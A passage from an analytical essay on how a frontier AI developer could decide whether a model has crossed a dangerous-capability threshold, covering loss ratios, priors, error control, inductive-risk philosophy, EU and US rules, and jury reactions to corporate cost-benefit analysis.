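If the loss ratio is extreme enough, the developer should make the same decision whatever its tests show. Kaivanto examines this possibility through two rival principles in technology policy. The best-known version of the precautionary principle, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Under the innovation principle, which European industry representatives have promoted since 2013, policymakers should take full account of how regulation affects innovation. Kaivanto argues that moderate versions of the two are compatible, because both follow from the same decision rule when the losses are lopsided in opposite directions.

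The argument uses signal detection theory, a method for setting a cutoff on a noisy measurement. Harmless products have test scores that follow a bell curve around one average, and harmful products have scores around a higher average. The distance between the averages, in standard deviations of the score, is the discriminability d′. A test with a larger d′ is better at telling the two apart. The cutoff that minimises expected loss, measured in standard deviations above the harmless average, is

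x* = d′/2 − ln(L × prior odds)/d′

The cutoff falls as L rises. If L is so large that nearly every product exceeds the cutoff, a regulator can impose precautions without waiting for the result. The regulator can let the innovation go ahead if L is so small that almost no product exceeds it.

Kaivanto lets the regulator decide what counts as "nearly every". If it means that even a harmless product has a 99% chance of exceeding the cutoff, the evidence stops mattering when

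L × prior odds ≥ e^(2.33d′ + d′²/2)

At the other extreme, a harmful product has only a 1% chance of exceeding the cutoff when L × prior odds is at or below the reciprocal of that number. With the 15.9% prior from the worked example, the limits are:

| Discriminability d′ | Almost never declare if L is below | Almost always declare if L is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (useless test) | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 19 |
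| 1 | 0.31 | 90 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 4,100 |
| 3 | 0.00005 | 510,000 |

How large the loss ratio must be before the test result hardly matters therefore depends heavily on the test. A developer with L = 100 should declare the threshold crossed almost regardless of the result if d′ is 1, but should pay close attention to the result if d′ is 2.

Suppose models on the two sides of the threshold typically differ by 10 index points. The test in the worked example has a standard error of 5 points, so d′ is 2. Uncertainty about the elicitation shortfall raises the standard error to 6.4 and lowers d′ to 1.6, so the upper limit drops from 4,100 to about 680. The limits are closer together for models near the threshold, because those models differ by much less than 10 points.

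Distrust of the science has the same effect as a poor test. People who give it no weight are in effect using d′ = 0. Kaivanto expects them to split into two camps according to how they see the losses, with one demanding a ban and the other demanding no restrictions.

Kaivanto describes an "amber light" between the limits and recommends waiting and monitoring there. But the model contains only two actions, intervening and not intervening, so it can't show that waiting is better than acting on the test result.

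Kaivanto also doubts that the method can work for general-purpose AI, because its uses are too open-ended for anyone to list the losses that errors could cause. This objection is weaker for a capability threshold, which concerns one kind of dangerous ability and a stated set of safeguards. It is still serious when the response to a crossing is to withhold the whole model, since the lost benefits could then come from almost any use.

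### Unbounded losses

Some people believe that no benefit could justify even a tiny added chance of a catastrophe such as human extinction. On this view, the loss from a missed crossing is infinite and the cutoff is zero, which is the literal meaning of "cannot rule out".

Kaivanto replies that losses must be finite for decision theory to apply. The theory's continuity axiom requires every bad outcome to be an acceptable risk when its probability is small enough, and an infinite loss never is. This will not persuade someone who rejects the axiom, but infinite losses also cause a practical problem. Declaring might slightly raise the chance of catastrophe, for instance by keeping a useful model from people who defend against pandemics. Declaring and not declaring would then both have an infinite expected loss, and the rule could not choose between them.

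A defender of the absolute view could answer that the developer should take the action with the lower chance of catastrophe and consider other losses only to break ties. This rule gives a decision, but it lets a one-in-a-trillion difference in the chance of catastrophe outweigh any ordinary benefit, and nobody can estimate probabilities that finely.

Even extinction gives a finite ratio if the developer puts a finite value on it. At $10 million a life, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80,000 trillion. If a model above the threshold raised the yearly chance of extinction by one in a million, safeguards averted half of that added risk, and a false alarm cost $50 million, L would be 800. If the increase were one in a billion, L would be 0.8. Counting future generations would raise both figures, perhaps enormously. L therefore depends on a tiny probability and a disputed value.

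Less extreme disasters can cause a similar difficulty. If harm ten times as large is always ten times less likely, each tenfold increase in harm adds the same amount to the expected loss. In the invented estimate, adding a 0.1% chance of $1 trillion in harm and a 0.01% chance of $10 trillion would raise L from 10 to 30. The developer should therefore state the largest harm it has counted. With a ratio as high as 1,000, the developer would also have to distinguish a 0.05% chance of a crossing from a 0.2% chance, and present tests are unlikely to be precise enough. It might do better to apply the safeguards to every new flagship model instead.

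### The decision in the worked example

At a loss ratio of L = 10, the developer should declare the threshold crossed if the probability of crossing is above 9.1%. That probability is 9.0% before correcting for the elicitation shortfall and 21.1% after, so the developer should declare only if it makes the correction. At L = 3, the cutoff is 25%, and the developer should not declare in either case.

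The expected losses show how close each decision is:

| Crossing probability | Loss ratio L | Expected loss from declaring | Expected loss from not declaring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0% (uncorrected) | 10 | $45.5 million | $45.0 million |
| 21.1% (corrected) | 10 | $39.5 million | $105.5 million |
| 9.0% (uncorrected) | 3 | $45.5 million | $13.5 million |
| 21.1% (corrected) | 3 | $39.5 million | $31.7 million |

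At L = 10, the expected losses of declaring and not declaring differ by only $0.5 million without the correction, but with it, not declaring has an expected loss $66 million higher than declaring.

To decide, the developer only needs to know whether L is above or below the break-even loss ratio, which is 3.7 for the corrected probability and 10.1 for the uncorrected one. The correction therefore changes the decision only if L lies between those two values. If the developer accepts the correction and the other invented figures, it should declare the threshold crossed unless it thinks the added yearly chance of the attack is below about 0.37%.

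## Whether the decision survives other priors

The crossing probability of 21.1% in the worked example depends partly on a trend forecast of 150, and another competent analyst could have forecast 145 or 158. If the decision changes with the forecast, the developer's opinion about the trend matters as much as its tests.

### The case against priors

Precise tests bring the estimates of people with different priors close together, but tests for rare and dangerous behaviour are often weak. The 520 clean prompts in the earlier example multiplied the odds of elevated risk by only 0.77. An analyst who began at 5% would end at 3.9%, and one who began at 30% would end at 25%. With a cutoff of 9.1%, only the second analyst would declare the threshold crossed, and the test would change neither analyst's decision. A larger test may not help. On Kaur's assumptions, even 100,000 clean prompts can't halve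 the odds if the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

Some critics conclude that priors are arbitrary, because when two reasonable forecasts differ, nothing makes either one correct. Others fear that a developer could manipulate the result by picking a prior that lets it avoid a burdensome declaration. The most radical critics hold that probabilities are meaningless for unprecedented events.

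### Sceptical and alarmed forecasts

A developer can respond to the objection that its prior is arbitrary by reporting its result under several priors. In the worked example, a sceptical analyst who expects progress to slow might forecast 145, and an alarmed one who expects it to speed up might forecast 158. Each prior has a standard deviation of 10 points. The test score, corrected for the elicitation shortfall, is 158 with a standard error of 6.4.

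| Trend forecast | Crossing probability | Break-even loss ratio | Decision at L = 10 | Decision at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145 (sceptical) | 14.2% | 6.0 | Declare | Do not declare |
| 150 (original) | 21.1% | 3.7 | Declare | Do not declare |
| 158 (alarmed) | 35.5% | 1.8 | Declare | Declare |

At L = 10, the analysts don't need to agree on the trend. Only a forecast below about 140 would reverse the decision to declare, and the previous model scored 144, so an analyst would have to expect the new model to be worse than its predecessor. At L = 3, any forecast above 152.4 justifies declaring. That is only 2.4 points above the original forecast, and the trend line is uncertain by 6 points, so the decision not to declare is fragile.

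The decision at L = 10 also depends on the width of the prior, so varying only the forecast makes the decision look more robust than it is. With a forecast of 150 and a standard deviation of 20 points, the crossing probability is 32.6%. If the standard deviation is 6 points, which reflects only the uncertainty in the trend line, the probability falls to 7.6%, below the cutoff.

A table like this shows which disagreements about priors change the decision, but it can't settle those disagreements. A developer could also make its decision look robust by including only similar priors.

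### Deciding over a set of priors

Robust Bayesian methods give a single decision even when different priors in a set would lead to different ones. Robbins proposed the best-known rule, gamma-minimax, in 1951. For each action, the developer finds the highest expected loss under any prior in the set, then takes the action for which that loss is lowest. This gives the ordinary Bayesian decision if the set contains one prior, and the minimax decision if it contains every possible prior (*Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors* (2022)). Using every prior removes the subjective choice of priors, but *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) describes this as "maximally conservative", because each rule is judged by the least favourable case.

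Suppose the set contains every forecast from 145 to 158, L is 3 and a false alarm costs $50 million. The largest expected loss from declaring is 0.858 × $50 million = $42.9 million, under the forecast of 145. The largest expected loss from not declaring is 0.355 × $150 million = $53.3 million, under the forecast of 158. The developer should declare because its worst-case expected loss is smaller, even though the original forecast favours not declaring.

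The method also helps with assumptions that the data can do little to correct. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) keeps a single prior for whatever the data can inform and takes the worst case over the rest. In the worked example, a single test score reveals little about the elicitation shortfall. If the developer keeps the forecast of 150 but allows any shortfall from 0 to 6 points, the crossing probability ranges from 9.0% to 39%. This range is wider than the one from the three trend forecasts, so a developer that varied only its trend prior would miss the larger source of uncertainty.

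One problem with deciding over a set of priors is how to define the worst case. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2024) points out that the criteria in use do not generally agree. At L = 3, the developer could instead judge each action by how much worse it might be than the better action under the same prior. That difference is at most $21.6 million for declaring and $21.1 million for not declaring, so on this criterion the developer should not declare.

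The decision can also depend on when the developer chooses. With a single prior, the best plan made before a test is still the best after it, but *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) shows that this can fail with a set of priors. In the example at L = 3, the gamma-minimax plan made before the test is to declare at any score of 152.7 or more. A developer that waits for the score and then applies the same criterion would declare only at 153.8 or more. A developer that had planned to declare at 153 could therefore make a reasonable case for not declaring once it saw that score.

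Losses that the decision cannot affect can still change what a worst-case rule recommends. At L = 2, gamma-minimax favours not declaring. If a model above the threshold would also do $500 million of harm that the safeguards cannot prevent, the expected loss of both actions rises by the same amount under any given forecast. But the alarmed forecast then becomes the worst case for declaring too, and the rule favours declaring. A developer can avoid this problem by counting only the extra cost of a wrong choice over the right one, as the loss table does.

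### Conservative Bayesian inference

Safety engineers have a related method, conservative Bayesian inference, for assessors who can't justify a complete prior. They developed it partly to prevent dangerously optimistic claims, according to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022). An assessor states only the probabilities that the evidence supports, such as a 34% chance that a quantity lies in a certain range. The method then finds the worst conclusion that any prior with those probabilities could give.

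The caution can greatly increase the amount of testing needed. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) considers software such as a nuclear plant's protection system. An assessor wants to be about 99% sure that the software will handle its next 46 demands without failing. Starting from a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate as equally likely, the assessor needs to see 4,602 demands without a failure. If the assessor keeps only three probabilities from that prior, the worst-case prior that matches them requires 46,861. For some sets of stated beliefs, no number of later successes would be enough after a single failure.

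In the worked example, suppose the developer commits only to a 15.9% prior probability that the model's capability is above 160. The worst-case crossing probability is then 100%, because a prior could place the remaining 84.1% at capabilities too low to have produced the score. If the developer can also defend the original prior's probabilities for the ranges below 140, from 140 to 150, and from 150 to 160, the worst case falls to 48%. As the developer adds finer ranges, the worst case approaches the original 21.1%.

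A developer that states its prior vaguely is therefore more likely to have to declare the threshold crossed, which gives it a reason to collect evidence. But it still has to justify the probabilities it does state. Salako and Muhammad describe the method's conservatism as "relative, not absolute", because the worst prior depends on the claim, the data and the statistical model. They also cite work in which small departures from the assumption that tests are independent changed the results significantly.

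### Fixing the prior before the test

Manipulation needs a different remedy, because a dishonest developer could also choose its set of priors to get the result it wants. It could do this through changes that might each look reasonable by themselves. In the example, lowering the forecast from 150 to 147 and the standard deviation from 10 to 7, perhaps by leaving one badly predicted model out of the trend, would reduce the crossing probability to 6.9%, which would let the developer avoid declaring at L = 10.

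Drug companies are similarly tempted to choose priors that favour their products. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), non-binding US draft guidance, asks companies to specify and justify the full prior in the trial protocol. Under the guidance, companies should decide in advance how they will select past studies, review all the relevant evidence, including any that suggests the drug doesn't work, and explain how they avoided picking favourable studies. They should also report the conclusions under a range of other reasonable priors.

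The FDA also asks how much the prior contributes, and suggests expressing this as an effective sample size. If the score in the worked example came from 60 tasks with a standard error of 5 points, the prior, with its standard deviation of 10, would carry as much information as 15 tasks. Readers can grasp a number of tasks more easily than a standard deviation. The FDA warns against a prior so strong that it would overwhelm any new data. A capability prior that no plausible test score could push above the cutoff would have this fault.

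Developers should also plan for results that contradict the prior. In the example, the corrected score is 8 points above the forecast. A typical gap would be √(10² + 6.4²) = 11.9 points, so the score doesn't contradict the forecast. A gap of 30 points would suggest that the forecast or the test was wrong.

Most of this would carry over to capability thresholds. A developer could record its prior, its allowance for the shortfall and its method of combining priors before testing begins. It would have to do so early, because staff learn a good deal about a model from training runs and informal use. Early commitment stops a developer from fitting the prior to the score, but the prior can still be biased from the start. The FDA can refuse a prior it finds unconvincing, but no regulator has a comparable role for capability thresholds.

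The guidance also allows companies to base a trial's success criteria on minimising expected loss, as the threshold decision rule does. Witold (2026), in *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials*, doubts that anyone could design a trial from the guidance's single paragraph on this option. A commenter on the post adds that the FDA would have to stay consistent as its reviewers change, because reviewers have their own priors.

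### Scoring past forecasts

A developer can detect bias in a record of past forecasts that it couldn't detect in a single forecast. To score that record, it needs a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Arawjo (2026) uses one such rule, the interval score, to compare statistical methods in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. For a 90% interval, the score is the interval's width plus 20 times the distance by which the true value falls outside it, and lower scores are better.

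Suppose a model's capability turns out to be 158. The original prior's 90% interval, 133.6 to 166.4, contains that value, so its score is just its width, about 33. An overconfident developer that gave an interval from 145 to 155 would score 70, which is 10 for the width plus 20 × 3 for missing by 3. Lower scores are better, so a developer that narrowed its priors to avoid declaring the threshold crossed would probably build up a poor record.

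The weakness is that developers release few flagship models. If forecasts typically miss by 10 points and are consistently 5 points too low, it would take about 16 models for the average error to reach twice its standard error. The record would also test only the forecasts of index scores, not whether 160 was the right threshold or whether testers drew out everything the models could do.

### Events without precedent

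The radical objection is that a model has either crossed the threshold or not, and nobody can count how often such models have crossed it before. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, accept that frequencies can't express a lack of knowledge. Risk scientists often use subjective probabilities instead, which describe an assessor's belief given the available evidence. An assessor can make such a probability concrete by comparing it with a familiar chance event. For example, assigning an event a probability between 25% and 50% means considering it at least as likely as two heads in two coin flips, and at most as likely as heads in one flip.

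The developer may need only an interval for the crossing probability. If it can say only that the probability is between 10% and 40%, the break-even loss ratio is between 1.5 and 9, so at L = 10 it should declare the threshold crossed. At L = 3 the cutoff is a probability of 25%, which falls inside the interval, so the developer needs some further rule. Wilson and colleagues would also rate the knowledge behind the figures as strong, moderate or weak. Readers could then see when a figure is a guess, but they would still need a rule for deciding whether to declare.

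*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) applies Bayesian methods to whether AI systems are conscious, a question on which past cases offer even less guidance than they do on capability thresholds. The model starts every system at a one-in-six probability of being conscious, and the report includes sensitivity tests so that readers can apply the priors they find most plausible. It also cautions against treating its probabilities as definitive.

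A critic can correctly reply that an expressed belief is still not knowledge, but the developer has to act. If it accepts a loss ratio of 10 and does not declare, it acts as though the crossing probability were below 9.1%, whether or not it states a probability. The objection is also weaker for the capability forecast than for a forecast of the harm that might follow a missed crossing, because the new model's score follows many earlier scores, while a catastrophe caused by such a model would have no precedent.

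### The frequentist alternative

A developer could avoid using a prior by controlling its error rates. It would assume that the model is above the threshold unless a test rejects this at the 5% level. In the worked example, it would declare the threshold crossed unless the uncorrected score was below 146.5. The score was 155, so the developer should declare. If the test model is right, this procedure misses at most 5% of the models at or above the threshold, whatever anyone believed beforehand. The Bayesian rule at L = 10 requires a declaration only if the score is at least 151, so it would miss 17% of models exactly at the threshold.

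This guarantee is useful when developers and their critics don't trust each other's priors. The FDA still allows companies to set the success criteria for some Bayesian trials so that the trials keep a conventional error rate, typically 2.5%.

Arawjo chose a frequentist approach for evalstats, a software package for analysing small AI evaluations, mostly for practical reasons. Priors can be hard for users to construct, many Bayesian methods need more computing, some of the Bayesian intervals tested were too wide, and part of the intended audience expects frequentist results. Arawjo also acknowledges that Bayesian methods can be more principled for small studies, can use earlier information, and give the kind of probability that people often mistakenly think confidence intervals provide. One of the package's recommended methods is Bayesian.

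The simulations behind evalstats also show that assumptions other than the prior can mislead. In one demonstration, six language models graded student essays on four topics, and their average scores agreed substantially with human ratings. A standard test on those scores found a difference between topics, with a p-value of 0.0002. The human ratings of all the essays gave a p-value of 0.47, which is no evidence of a difference. A developer that lets a language model grade its dangerous-capability tests could make the same mistake, whether or not its analysis used a prior.

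Error control also has drawbacks. With the 5% test, the developer would raise a false alarm for 53% of models whose true capability is 150, and it could not use strong evidence from earlier models to reduce that figure. It would still have to judge the elicitation shortfall, because the allowance for it comes from the developer's beliefs and not from random variation in the test.

Dropping the prior doesn't prevent manipulation either. If a developer ran five independent tests on a model exactly at the threshold and reported only the most favourable, the chance of wrongly clearing the model would rise from 5% to 23%. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) analyses a related problem, in which a company knows how good its drug is, the regulator doesn't, and the company decides whether to pay for a trial. If a trial costs $10 million, approval is worth $1 billion and a useless drug has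 a 2.5% chance of passing, the company can expect to gain $15 million by testing a drug it knows to be useless. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) shows how a regulator could choose its p-value threshold to account for such incentives. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) extends the approach to experiments that change as results arrive.

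Even if a test's error rate is correct, it isn't enough to work out how many of the cleared models are dangerous. Suppose developers apply the 5% test to 100 models, each with a true capability of either 160 or 145. If 20 are at 160, the test will clear about 62 models, one of them wrongly. If 80 are at 160, it will clear about 19, four of them wrongly. To know which case applies, an evaluator needs prior information about how common dangerous models are. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) similarly concludes that, without further assumptions about companies' behaviour and priors, a drug regulator cannot guarantee a tighter limit on the share of approved drugs that don't work.

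## Who sets the loss weights and who can check them

A developer can score its priors against later results, but it cannot test its loss ratio this way, because the ratio is a judgement about how much danger other people should accept. A company that sets its own ratio makes this judgement while bearing most of the losses from false alarms and little of the harm from missed crossings.

In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (2025), Newman, Raman and colleagues object to private companies alone deciding what is safe enough. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an alert threshold for cyberattacks. Newman and colleagues welcomed the disclosure but found it "chilling" that Google alone had decided how to determine the dangerous level, whether the model had reached it and how to respond. Even the industry's own Frontier Model Forum thinks that setting limits on risk involves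 difficult value judgements, which companies should discuss with others first.

### Counting only the company's costs

In the invented estimate, a missed crossing costs society $500 million and a false alarm $50 million, so L = 10. Suppose the developer bears only 5% of the harm from a missed crossing, through lawsuits and lost customers, but the whole cost of a false alarm. It might also lose $50 million in sales to rivals during a delay, which mostly isn't a loss to society.

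| Costs counted | Missed crossing | False alarm | L | Declaration cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | $500 million | $50 million | 10 | 9.1% |
| The company's, without lost sales | $25 million | $50 million | 0.5 | 67% |
| The company's, with lost sales | $25 million | $100 million | 0.25 | 80% |

With a crossing probability of 21.1%, the developer should declare the threshold crossed if it counts everyone's costs, but not if it counts only its own. The two decisions would match only if the developer bore at least 37% of the harm from a missed crossing, or 75% if it also counted lost sales. Lawsuits could raise its share, but no company can pay out more than it owns, so much of the harm from the worst disasters would still fall on others.

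The 5% is invented, and many developers surely care about more than their own losses. But the objection doesn't depend on bad faith. A developer could follow the decision rule exactly and still decide badly for everyone else, because the rule uses whatever losses the developer enters.

### Rudner and Jeffrey

A company might hope to avoid the objection by keeping values out of its technical work, so that evaluators establish the facts and someone else weighs the harm. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether this is possible. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that it isn't:

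1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be.
4. Scientists, as scientists, therefore make value judgements.

Rudner pointed out that we would want to be surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He also wondered how probable the Manhattan Project's scientists had required it to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had even thought of the problem in those terms. Readers could ask the same questions about a developer's determination.

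Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that the conclusion follows but argued that scientists should report probabilities and let other people apply their own losses, rather than accept or reject hypotheses at all. If a test suggests that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus, a doctor vaccinating children needs to be surer of this than a vet vaccinating pet monkeys. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe can't serve both, because always using the doctor's standard would be wrong for the vet.

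Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties with his view. The same problem arises in the worked example, where the 21.1% depends on accepting that the elicitation shortfall averages about 3 points. The developer can put a distribution on that figure too, as the example does, but at some point it has to accept an assumption without putting a distribution on it.

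Jeffrey's argument is strongest when many people will use the same result for different purposes. A determination concerns one stated set of safeguards, which makes it more like Rudner's factory examples, but a crossing probability can inform several decisions. If that probability is 21.1%, a developer deciding whether to add a misuse filter, with L = 3, should not declare a crossing, while one deciding whether to publish the model's weights, with L = 100, should. Reporting only that the model "has not crossed" would mislead the second developer.

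### Values inside the evidence

Douglas (2000) argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that scientists make value judgements before they have any probability to report. They risk error when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results, and Douglas argues that at each stage they should consider who would suffer from a mistake.

Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Regulators relied on it heavily. Pathologists examined the same slides of female rats' livers three times and counted very different numbers of animals with tumours:

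| Daily dose (nanograms per kg) | 1978 | 1980 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

The US Environmental Protection Agency requested the 1980 count, and the paper industry requested the 1990 one. Maine relaxed its regulation after the 1990 count. The seven pathologists who did that count could not agree on how to classify the growths, so they decided by majority vote. Classifying borderline growths as harmless could lead to too little regulation, and classifying them as cancer could lead to too much.

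Hiding the dose from the pathologists would have helped only partly, because they could have recognised livers from the two higher doses by their other damage. People who grade AI models' answers may likewise be able to tell which answers come from the more capable model. In Douglas's account, values help scientists decide which errors to risk, but they are not evidence that a hypothesis is true.

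Suppose the test in the worked example produced some borderline answers. Grading them all as failures would lower the score by 3 points and give a crossing probability of 11.6%. Grading them all as successes would raise the score by 3 points and give a probability of 34.2%. At L = 10, the developer should declare either way, but at L = 3 the graders would in effect make the decision.

Caution can also be counted twice, once in the grading and again in the loss weights. Graders who treat every borderline answer as a success, to be safe, multiply the odds of a crossing by 1.9 from those implied by the original probability of 21.1%. If a regulator has set L at 10, the developer will then decide as if L were about 19.

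### Who could set or check the ratio

Jeffrey's division of labour could still work for capability thresholds, with evaluators reporting a probability and another body setting L. But that body would also have to approve the rules for borderline answers, and the evaluators would have to report how much the probability changes under other reasonable rules, so that others could see how much the evaluators' judgements still affect the result.

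The developer could set the ratio itself and publish it. Readers could then compare developers, and would notice if one lowered its ratio just before a profitable launch. But a developer could still choose a low ratio from the start, and readers still couldn't check the crossing probability.

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable, and note that they can consult the public first. One ratio would not suit every case, because L depends on the safeguards and on how long a mistake would last. A regulator could instead fix the value judgements, such as the money value of preventing a death and the largest harm to count, and leave companies to estimate the rest. The US Department of Transportation already publishes a value for preventing a death ($9.1 million in 2015). A regulator may be biased towards setting the ratio too high,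 because people are more likely to blame it for a disaster than for a delay.

An outside reviewer could recompute the whole decision with its own prior, shortfall allowance and losses. This is the only one of these arrangements that checks the probability as well as the ratio. The reviewer would need the test results, which developers may redact, as Anthropic did with much of METR's evidence. The reviewer would also need to be independent, and Newman and colleagues doubt that bodies funded almost entirely by leading developers can be independent.

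Outsiders could also infer the loss ratio L from past decisions, provided the developer recorded its crossing probabilities at the time. L is at least the break-even loss ratio if the developer declared a crossing, and at most that ratio if it did not. A developer that declared at a probability of 10% has an L of at least 9. If it later did not declare at 15%, its implied L would be at most 5.7. The two decisions would be inconsistent unless a false alarm had become more harmful or a missed crossing less harmful. This method doesn't require anyone to state their values, but developers make few determinations and do not publish the probabilities.

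### What the law requires

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), written by independent experts, has the most detailed rules on accepting risk. Companies that sign it must set criteria for accepting systemic risks, judge whether their model's risks are acceptable, and use that judgment to decide whether to go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model. They must also apply a safety margin for uncertainty, including the possibility that tests missed some of the model's capabilities. But the companies choose the criteria and the size of the margin, and the code doesn't set a required probability or loss ratio.

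A regulator could work out the ratio of loss weights a margin implies if the developer disclosed the margin's width and the standard deviation of the posterior.

The European Commission describes the code as voluntary, but companies can use it to comply with binding duties under the AI Act. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent companies its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The office may struggle to recompute many decisions because its evaluation unit has only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

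The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code also requires signatories to assign four internal roles: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A company could have its oversight body set the ratio L, its risk owners apply it and its assurance staff recompute the decision. The team that wants to launch a model would then not choose L, but everyone involved would still work for the same company.

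US state law requires less. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, makes the largest developers publish how they define and assess their thresholds and how they apply safeguards. It does not specify how sure they must be that a model is below a threshold, or how wide a margin to leave. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect only in 2027.

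### Arguments against stating a ratio

Critics can object that an L of 10 looks more exact than it is. Publishing a range for L alongside the break-even loss ratio would let readers see whether the uncertainty could change the decision.

An explicit cutoff also gives companies a reason to manipulate their estimates. Koessler and colleagues warn that limits on risk may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. A declaration cutoff creates the same incentive, and a company could respond by, for instance, assuming too small an elicitation shortfall. A vague standard has no specific number to stay under, but a company can relax it without anyone noticing.

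The most practical objection is legal. After a disaster, a plaintiff's lawyer could show a jury that the developer had calculated an 8% chance of a crossing, compared the harm with its own costs and released the model without the stronger safeguards. General Motors faced this problem over a 1973 memo in which an engineer valued each death from fuel fires at $200,000 and concluded that preventing all such fires would be worth about $2.20 per new car to the company. The memo played a central role in a 1999 case in which a jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages to six people burned in a GM car.

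Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, describes experiments with almost 700 people eligible for jury service. They read about a car company that had declined to spend $40 million on a design change expected to prevent ten deaths, and decided whether to award punitive damages. Different groups read different accounts of what the company had done beforehand:

| The company's analysis | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
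|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | $1 million |
| Valued a life at $800,000, the damages courts had awarded | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Valued a life at $3 million, the regulator's figure | No lower | $10 million |
| Done by an engineer but not used | 89% | $3 million |
| Used, with an explanation of how similar studies had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

When a company valued lives more highly, jurors set larger penalties, perhaps because they started from the company's figure and went above it. An early abstract (Viscusi 2000, in *Corporate Risk Analysis*) reported that risk analysis also made punitive damages more frequent, but the later account doesn't support this.

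The experiments don't fully isolate the effect of doing an analysis. The company that did none believed the risk was not significant, so jurors may have been punishing the others partly for what they knew about the risk. The explanation in the last row also mentioned the company's other safety improvements, and this may have helped the company more than the case for cost-benefit analysis did. MacCoun suggests in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that the results may show a clash of values rather than a bias. If people think it wrong to trade lives for money at all, a better explanation of the method may not persuade them.

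In 2008 the US Supreme Court declined to rely on a group of mock-jury studies, including a book co-written by Viscusi, because Exxon had partly funded the work (*Exxon-tainted research?* quotes the ruling). In *Academic Integrity and Legal Scholarship in the Wake of Exxon Shipping*, Epstein and Clarke (2010) argue that courts should judge studies by their reliability, validity and transparency, not only by who paid for them.

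Viscusi proposes a legal safe harbour. If a company's analysis followed federal procedures and used the government's value of a life, plaintiffs could not use it against the company. The protection would not apply if the analysis favoured a safety measure and the company still rejected it. An AI developer couldn't use such a rule yet, because no agency has approved a method or figures for capability thresholds. If a regulator set the value judgements in L, it would be safer for companies to write their calculations down. Viscusi suggests that companies might eventually file their analyses with the government for approval, which would also let someone outside the company check them.

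### Whether a ratio is unavoidable

Supporters of explicit ratios can answer that every cutoff implies a ratio, whether or not anyone writes it down. In the GM case, the plaintiffs said the company could have removed the risk by moving the fuel tank, at a cost of $8.59 a car. On Viscusi's figures of 5 million cars a year and 55 deaths, declining to do so implied a value of at most about $780,000 per life, and this would have been true even without a memo. Because the memo contained GM's figures, Viscusi could identify the company's mistake. He calculates that the change would have been worth $77 a car at the $7 million per life that economists then estimated.

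This answer supports Rudner's point that nobody can decide without weighing the errors. It doesn't establish that a company should publish its weights, and it doesn't reduce the legal risk of doing so, since a jury may punish a company that stated its ratio more severely than one that didn't.

The implied ratio also depends on the crossing probability. If a company never calculated that probability, outsiders have to estimate it themselves. In the worked example, someone who accepts the elicitation correction would infer from a decision not to declare that L was at most 3.7, while someone who rejects the correction would infer that it was at most 10.1. The two could therefore disagree about how reckless the company had been.

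Some people would reject the comparison itself. Koessler and colleagues mention that a risk may be acceptable because the people affected have consented to it. Someone who opposes releasing a model because the public has not consented acts as if L were high, but describing their objection as a high L would misrepresent their reason.

A developer worried about lawsuits could publish the crossing probability and the break-even loss ratio without putting a price on lives. Anyone whose own loss ratio is higher could then object to a decision not to declare. The probability alone might still hurt the developer in court. In a case over a fire in a GM truck, jurors who had seen the company's analysis kept telling an interviewer that the company "knew".

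## Declaring now, testing further or adding temporary safeguards

The loss table included only two choices, declaring the threshold crossed or not declaring it. In practice, the developer can also postpone the decision and run another test, with or without temporary safeguards in the meantime. The best choice is still the one with the lowest expected loss.

### What another test is worth

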